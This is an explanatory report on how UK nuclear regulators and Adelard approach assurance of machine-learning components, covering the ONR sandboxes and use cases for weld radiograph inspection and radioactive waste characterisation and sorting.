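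Plausible errors are a serious problem because AI often does jobs that conventional software cannot. If a conventional program could always tell whether a drum was corroded, the model would be unnecessary. Another AI model, preferably a simpler one, might monitor the first, but it would need its own justification. If both models were trained on the same photographs, they might make the same mistakes.

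That often leaves a person as the final check, which works only if the person notices the error, understands it and acts in time. On the screen, a wrong "sound" label on a corroded drum looks the same as a correct one, so the operator would have to inspect the drum or photograph to find the mistake. Doing that for every drum would remove most of the benefit of automation. Adelard thinks operators need to be able to do the task themselves, but they may lose that skill if the AI usually does it. It also warns that organisations may put a person in the loop mainly to have someone to blame.

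Alternatively, the person can decide first and the AI can flag any disagreement. The model then acts as an extra check on tiring or repetitive work, and its errors need not override a good decision. This still depends on operators taking the warnings seriously and staying careful rather than relying on the AI to catch their mistakes.

### Where Adelard and ONR differ

In the 2021 report, Adelard called ONR's safety principles strong but said the guidance needed more interpretation before anyone could apply it to AI. It was more critical of the two legs, production excellence and independent assessment, which it thought people could read in at least three ways. Each leg might have to prove by itself that the software is fit for purpose, the independent leg might only need to investigate weak points in the production case, or production excellence might concern the process and independent assessment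 the product. Adelard also found little explanation of how much each recommended technique contributes to reliability, which makes it hard to choose a substitute when a technique does not work on a trained model.

Adelard therefore suggested that ONR consider replacing the two legs with more detailed claims about a system's properties, each with its own argument and evidence. A case for the drum classifier might include claims that the training photographs cover every type of drum in the store, that the model detects corrosion above a certain size at a stated rate, and that unclear photographs go to a person. Assessors would look for evidence both for and against each claim. Adelard repeated the suggestion in the 2026 route map, but in its companion report it still expects AI systems to follow the two-legged approach. Dutyholders cannot yet rely on the replacement, because it is still a proposal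 for ONR to explore.

ONR was more confident in April 2026, when it published *Regulatory sandboxing* after trial exercises with operators. It concluded that the goal-setting framework was suitable for AI and found no fundamental reason why the two proposed uses would be incompatible with it. These findings were not a formal regulatory position. The draft principles that followed in July kept the two legs.

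These views only partly conflict. ONR's conclusion means that an operator could in principle make an acceptable case under the existing framework. Adelard does not deny this, but doubts that operators can yet produce enough evidence about the AI component itself. ONR acknowledges no recognised consensus exists on how to assure AI, and says extra protective measures may be appropriate during commissioning and early operation. In 2024 it also accepted that confidence in a system might have to come from its architecture. The two views differ most clearly over the two legs, though a dutyholder may already propose another approach if it achieves equivalent safety.

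ONR and Adelard also differ over pace. ONR's trial was meant to accelerate deployment and move gradually towards uses with more autonomy and greater safety significance. Adelard's route map has three overlapping phases. The industry would spend one to two years identifying the gaps, introduce the first AI components in low-integrity applications within one to five years, and move to more critical uses, such as control rooms, within three to ten. Adelard had proposed the same timescales in June 2021. In March 2026, it judged that the industry was still in the early stages of phase 1.

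## Trial assurance cases built by regulators and operators

ONR and several operators have drafted parts of assurance cases for particular uses of AI to try to work out what an acceptable case would need. They did so in regulatory sandboxes, where regulators and operators explore how to justify a new technology before anyone applies to use it. ONR and the Environment Agency, which regulates radioactive waste and discharges in England, ran a pilot that ended in 2023 and a larger project in 2025–26. Both consisted of workshops, and neither led to a regulatory decision. At the launch of the larger project, ONR told participants that taking part was not a short cut through its usual processes or an endorsement of any technology.

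### The 2023 pilot

A government grant of £170,950 supported the pilot, according to ONR's *Outcomes of nuclear AI regulatory sandbox pilot published* (2023). An industry forum also paid Adelard to write parts of mock safety, security and environment cases for two uses of AI. One was analysing inspection data to find defects in plant structures before the structures fail. The other was in a robot that handles highly radioactive material in a glovebox. A person either controls the robot while AI prevents collisions, or supervises remotely while the robot works by itself.

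The final report on the pilot is ONR and the Environment Agency's *Regulators’ Pioneer Fund (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology)*. Because nobody could yet quantify the reliability of an AI component, the participants advised dutyholders to assume that it will fail (a probability of 1) wherever its failure could have significant consequences. For the glovebox, the dutyholder would have to ask what happens if the arm hits the wall as hard as it can. The participants' main answer was to replace the glovebox with a containment strong enough to withstand any force the arm might exert in a fault. The case for the containment would then not depend on how often the AI makes a mistake.

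They also advised introducing AI in phases. It might start in an advisory role, then take on more authority as operators gain experience with equipment that has no safety significance. An operator moving a model to a new use should presume that the existing training data is inadequate unless it can show otherwise. They also recommended locking the algorithms, because a system that keeps learning might conflict with the licence conditions on modifications and operating instructions.

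### How the 2025–26 sandbox worked

The second project ran from September 2025 to March 2026, with about £250,000 from a government fund for AI projects by regulators (ONR, 2025). ONR counts ten project partners, apparently including itself. Four were operators: Rolls-Royce Submarines, Sellafield Limited, Nuclear Restoration Services, and NNB Generation Company, which is building the Hinkley Point C power station. The others were the Environment Agency, the Health and Safety Executive, the Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator, TÜV SÜD and the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy. The summary report is dated April 2026.

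Paolo Picca, ONR's innovation lead, told Hall in *Exploring AI in nuclear regulation* that because time was short, ONR gave priority to ideas that licensees had already explored internally. All the chosen uses involved narrow machine learning, in which a model learns one task from labelled examples, and all the models would stay fixed after training. The conclusions therefore apply to some of the kinds of AI that are easier to justify.

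For each use, the participants first met online for two hours to discuss how people do the job now and what the AI would do. In a half-day session, they agreed on the problem and refined a draft assurance case. They then met in person for a day to develop the most important parts, look for obstacles that could rule the idea out, and compare AI with conventional solutions. The mock cases rested on three claims:

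- The requirements for the system are sufficiently defined.
- The system meets the requirements initially.
- The system meets the requirements in the future.

Adelard's framework for the 2023 pilot contained the same claims, plus the claim that a system satisfying the requirements is acceptably safe, secure and environmentally sound. Without that claim, a system could meet every requirement and still be dangerous because the requirements were wrong.

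One workshop introduced a method for building this kind of case, Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS). The University of York published its first version in February 2021 (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*). Its six stages run alongside the development of the model, and Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, illustrate them with a car that recognises road signs. For a model that inspects welds, they might work like this:

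1. **Scoping.** Engineers establish how the model's errors could cause harm, such as a missed defect that leads to a leak.
2. **Requirements.** They turn that hazard into something measurable, such as a minimum detection rate for each type of defect.
3. **Data.** They justify the images for training and testing.
4. **Learning.** They justify the choice of model, including its balance between misses and false alarms.
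5. **Verification.** They test the model, independently of its development, on new images that include difficult cases.
6. **Deployment.** They test it again on the equipment it will run on, and plan how to monitor it in service.

Each stage has a template for the argument and a list of the evidence it needs. Researchers have applied AMLAS to areas including sepsis treatment, emergency braking and wildfire detection. In one application, a tool for diagnosing prostate cancer, deployment revealed that the tool could classify a sample correctly but mark too little of the tissue. The designers had not identified this hazard and had to reconsider their hazard analysis, which is a good reason to treat future performance as a separate claim.

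Paterson and colleagues say AMLAS needs to be combined with guidance on the safety of the whole system, and they are still evaluating its effectiveness. A nuclear operator can use the AMLAS structure but still has to find the evidence. ONR expects that, in the near term, each use of AI will probably need its own evidence framework.

### Use case 1: weld radiographs

A radiograph of a weld can reveal pores, holes and places where the metal has not fused. Radiographers currently examine these images for defects that could let radioactive material leak. In the proposed system, one model would separate clear radiographs from those with defects, and another would identify which defects need action.

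ONR describes the radiographer's remaining role in two ways. In one, the radiographer reviews every image with an actionable defect and periodically checks the cleared ones. In the other, the radiographer only samples the AI's decisions. Either way, nobody would look at most of the cleared images, so this step would usually not catch a defect that the AI missed.

The target, which ONR says is the current industry standard, is to detect 90% of actionable defects with 95% confidence. By the same arithmetic as for failure-free tests, a model could meet it by finding 29 defects out of 29, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%. NASA guidance also gives 29 as the number of flawed specimens for a standard test of this kind. If the model missed one defect, it would have to find 45 out of 46.

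A model that passes could still miss 1 defect in 10. That is similar to the usual reliability claim for a class 3 system, the least demanding class, and 1,000 times weaker than the class 1 claim of 1 failure in 10,000 demands. The comparison is rough, because an inspection looks for hidden defects while a safety system responds to a fault in the plant. But it shows that most of the protection has to come from other sources, such as good welding and other barriers. Iowa State University's *Reliably Detected Flaw Size* makes a similar point about aircraft, where a single inspection of this quality may reduce the probability of catastrophic failure by only a factor of ten.

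Human inspectors also miss defects, and participants in the 2023 pilot put their detection rate at around 90%. But two radiographers may miss different defects, while a fixed model may miss the same kind every time. Many bad welds could then get through if one welding machine keeps producing that kind of defect.

Checking a sample would not solve this problem because it would catch few of the individual misses, though it could reveal that the AI has become much worse. Suppose 10,000 welds include 100 with actionable defects, and the AI finds 90 of them. If a radiographer re-examines a random 5% of the cleared images, the sample has only about a 40% chance of including any of the 10 missed defects.

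Evidence about defects is also scarce because nuclear manufacturing produces few of them. ONR suggests that developers consider early whether data from other applications or synthetic images would be appropriate. According to advice from the pilot, they should presume that borrowed data is inadequate until they show otherwise.

The developers also train and test the models only on images of defects. These tests could show how many defects a model finds, but would provide little evidence of how often it raises a false alarm on a sound weld.

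False alarms matter because a more sensitive model usually produces more of them. In the same example, a more sensitive setting might find 95 defects instead of 90 but flag 10% of the 9,900 sound welds instead of 2%. Radiographers would have to examine about 790 more images to find five more defects. Under the ALARP test, the dutyholder could reject that setting only if the extra work were grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. ONR estimates that the system could save about £20 million on a typical new-build project, but a more sensitive setting would reduce that saving.

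### Use case 2: radioactive waste

This use case covers two different tasks. In one, workers need to know how runny sludge is before deciding how much to put in a storage container called a skip. A camera would film drops of sludge, and an AI component would trace their outlines. Conventional algorithms would then estimate the sludge's strength from how the drops deform, and a qualified person would decide how much to put in the skip. Sellafield has published an estimate of £100 million to £500 million in potential savings.

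The preliminary target is for the AI to characterise at least two of every three drops correctly. The target could be this low because the operator could use the middle reading of each three, which would be acceptable whenever at least two were. If each reading had an 80% chance of being acceptable and the errors were independent, the middle one would be acceptable about 90% of the time. Using the middle reading would not help if a dirty lens spoiled all three.

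The training data did not yet exist when ONR described the system. The developers would probably create it on a test rig by dropping materials with known properties, and would then have to show that real sludge looks and behaves similarly. The person who fills the skip can catch a wrong reading only if they have some other reason to doubt it.

The other task is sorting intermediate-level waste from low-level waste, which is less radioactive and cheaper to store and dispose of. An AI component would pick out specific items by sight, as workers do now, and a conventional gamma detector would verify their radioactivity. The AI currently detects about 80% of the target items. The existing manual process combines careful inspection with gamma checks and has no misconsignments (waste sent to the wrong category). The aim is to sort faster without misconsigning any waste.

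The gamma check, as ONR describes it, would not catch items that the AI misses, because the detector checks the items that the AI identifies. To find the missed items, the detector would also have to scan the remaining waste, and ONR does not say whether it would.

The consequences of missing an item depend on what the AI is looking for. If it is picking intermediate-level items out of low-level waste, the ones it misses could go to the wrong disposal site. If it is picking low-level items out of intermediate-level waste, the ones it misses would only receive more expensive treatment than they need. Scanning everything would be safer, but the operator would then have to show what the AI adds.

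### Applying ALARP to AI

ONR concluded that established methods of risk assessment still work for systems that contain AI. It expects a dutyholder to compare AI with the alternatives over the system's lifetime. For waste sorting, the benefits could include less radiation exposure for workers and less waste in expensive storage. The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority has estimated savings of more than £400 million if operators use the technology widely. The new risks include misplaced waste that might go unnoticed for years.

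The manual process is a demanding benchmark. An AI component that finds 80% of the items could match it only if the surrounding system dealt with the rest. The dutyholder should also consider a partial measure, in which workers keep sorting the waste and the AI warns them about items they may have missed.

ONR acknowledges that scarce real-world data and incomplete requirements make these comparisons difficult.

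When the AI's reliability is uncertain, ONR advises operators to start with stricter controls and relax them if experience shows they are stricter than necessary. Operators may therefore need to design a facility so that they can change it later. They must also collect the right evidence. For example, to find out how many defects a weld model misses, radiographers would initially have to examine the images it cleared as well as those it flagged. If a project produced only 10 actionable defects a year, it would take about three years to see 29.

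### Changes in service

Planned upgrades and data drift can change how a model performs after it has passed its initial tests. ONR wants dutyholders to have a proportionate way of deciding what each change could affect, and does not expect a full revalidation every time. A new X-ray source might alter every image and require fresh detection tests, but a change to the inspection report's layout might need only a brief check.

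Paterson and colleagues recommend online monitoring to check whether the model still meets its requirements, and offline monitoring to check whether those requirements are still the right ones. Online monitoring is hard for a weld model because a missed defect looks like a sound weld in the records. The operator would need some other source of correct answers, such as regular tests with known defects.

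Moving a model to a new site or purpose also requires a new assessment. If a model was trained on submarine welds, an operator would have to validate it again before using it on welds at a power station. ONR thinks general lessons from the earlier use could speed this up, but they would help less if the new use relied more heavily on the AI.

### Operators' skills and suppliers' models

ONR expects the safety case to consider how relying on AI could affect people's skills and attention over time. This matters most where a person makes the final decision or must take over when the AI is unavailable. For example, a radiographer who examines only a sample of images will get less practice than one who examines them all, but must still judge the difficult cases. Participants in the pilot thought operators should initially distrust an AI system and challenge its output. They recognised that operators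 might eventually have to justify overruling it, which could discourage them from doing so.

A dutyholder remains accountable for a model it buys, so it has to understand how the model can fail and judge whether the model is adequate. ONR says the nuclear sector has limited expertise to do this. A supplier may also be reluctant to share commercially valuable training data or details of its model. The dutyholder should settle such matters early, including what evidence it can access, where the data and software came from, and how the supplier will control updates, since an unannounced update could invalidate the safety case.

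The sandbox was only a limited test of these arrangements. The operators were developing the weld system in-house and planned to do the same for sludge, so they did not have to rely on a supplier for most of the evidence.

### The result and the state of deployment

ONR found no fundamental incompatibility with the existing regulatory framework, but it based this finding on limited information and does not regard the report as a formal regulatory position. Whether the systems can meet safety and environmental requirements will depend on their detailed design, how they are used and the assurance that supports them. A separate, independent team would assess any actual application.

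When ONR published the report, it went further and said the project had demonstrated that operators could safely pursue a wider range of AI uses within the framework. The workshops do not support that claim, because participants discussed assurance cases for the systems without testing whether the systems were safe. In some proposals, the AI also had only a minor role and other steps would limit the harm from its mistakes, so the project provides little evidence about AI that performs a critical safety function.

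Paper exercises can reveal missing evidence, such as the sludge data, with little effort. They cannot establish whether a model will find real defects, whether radiographers will stay alert, or whether monitors will notice a gradual decline. Answering those questions requires trials and operating experience, which is scarce. ONR's *Accelerating deployment of artificial intelligence in nuclear installations* (June 2025) described only limited examples of AI in active use at nuclear installations, particularly in support of safety-related functions. ONR's April 2026 report gave much the same assessment.

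The June 2025 proposal also included exploring a framework for judging whether an AI system was ready for regulatory assessment. Possible criteria included an understanding of how the system fails, independent safeguards, and experience from trials or other industries. The final report left wider frameworks for later work, with a target of the end of 2026. ONR released some of the project's planning documents in July 2026 but withheld commercial details, including parts of the partner arrangements (ONR, 2026). It plans to review the project with its partners in early 2027, including how far the proposed uses have advanced.
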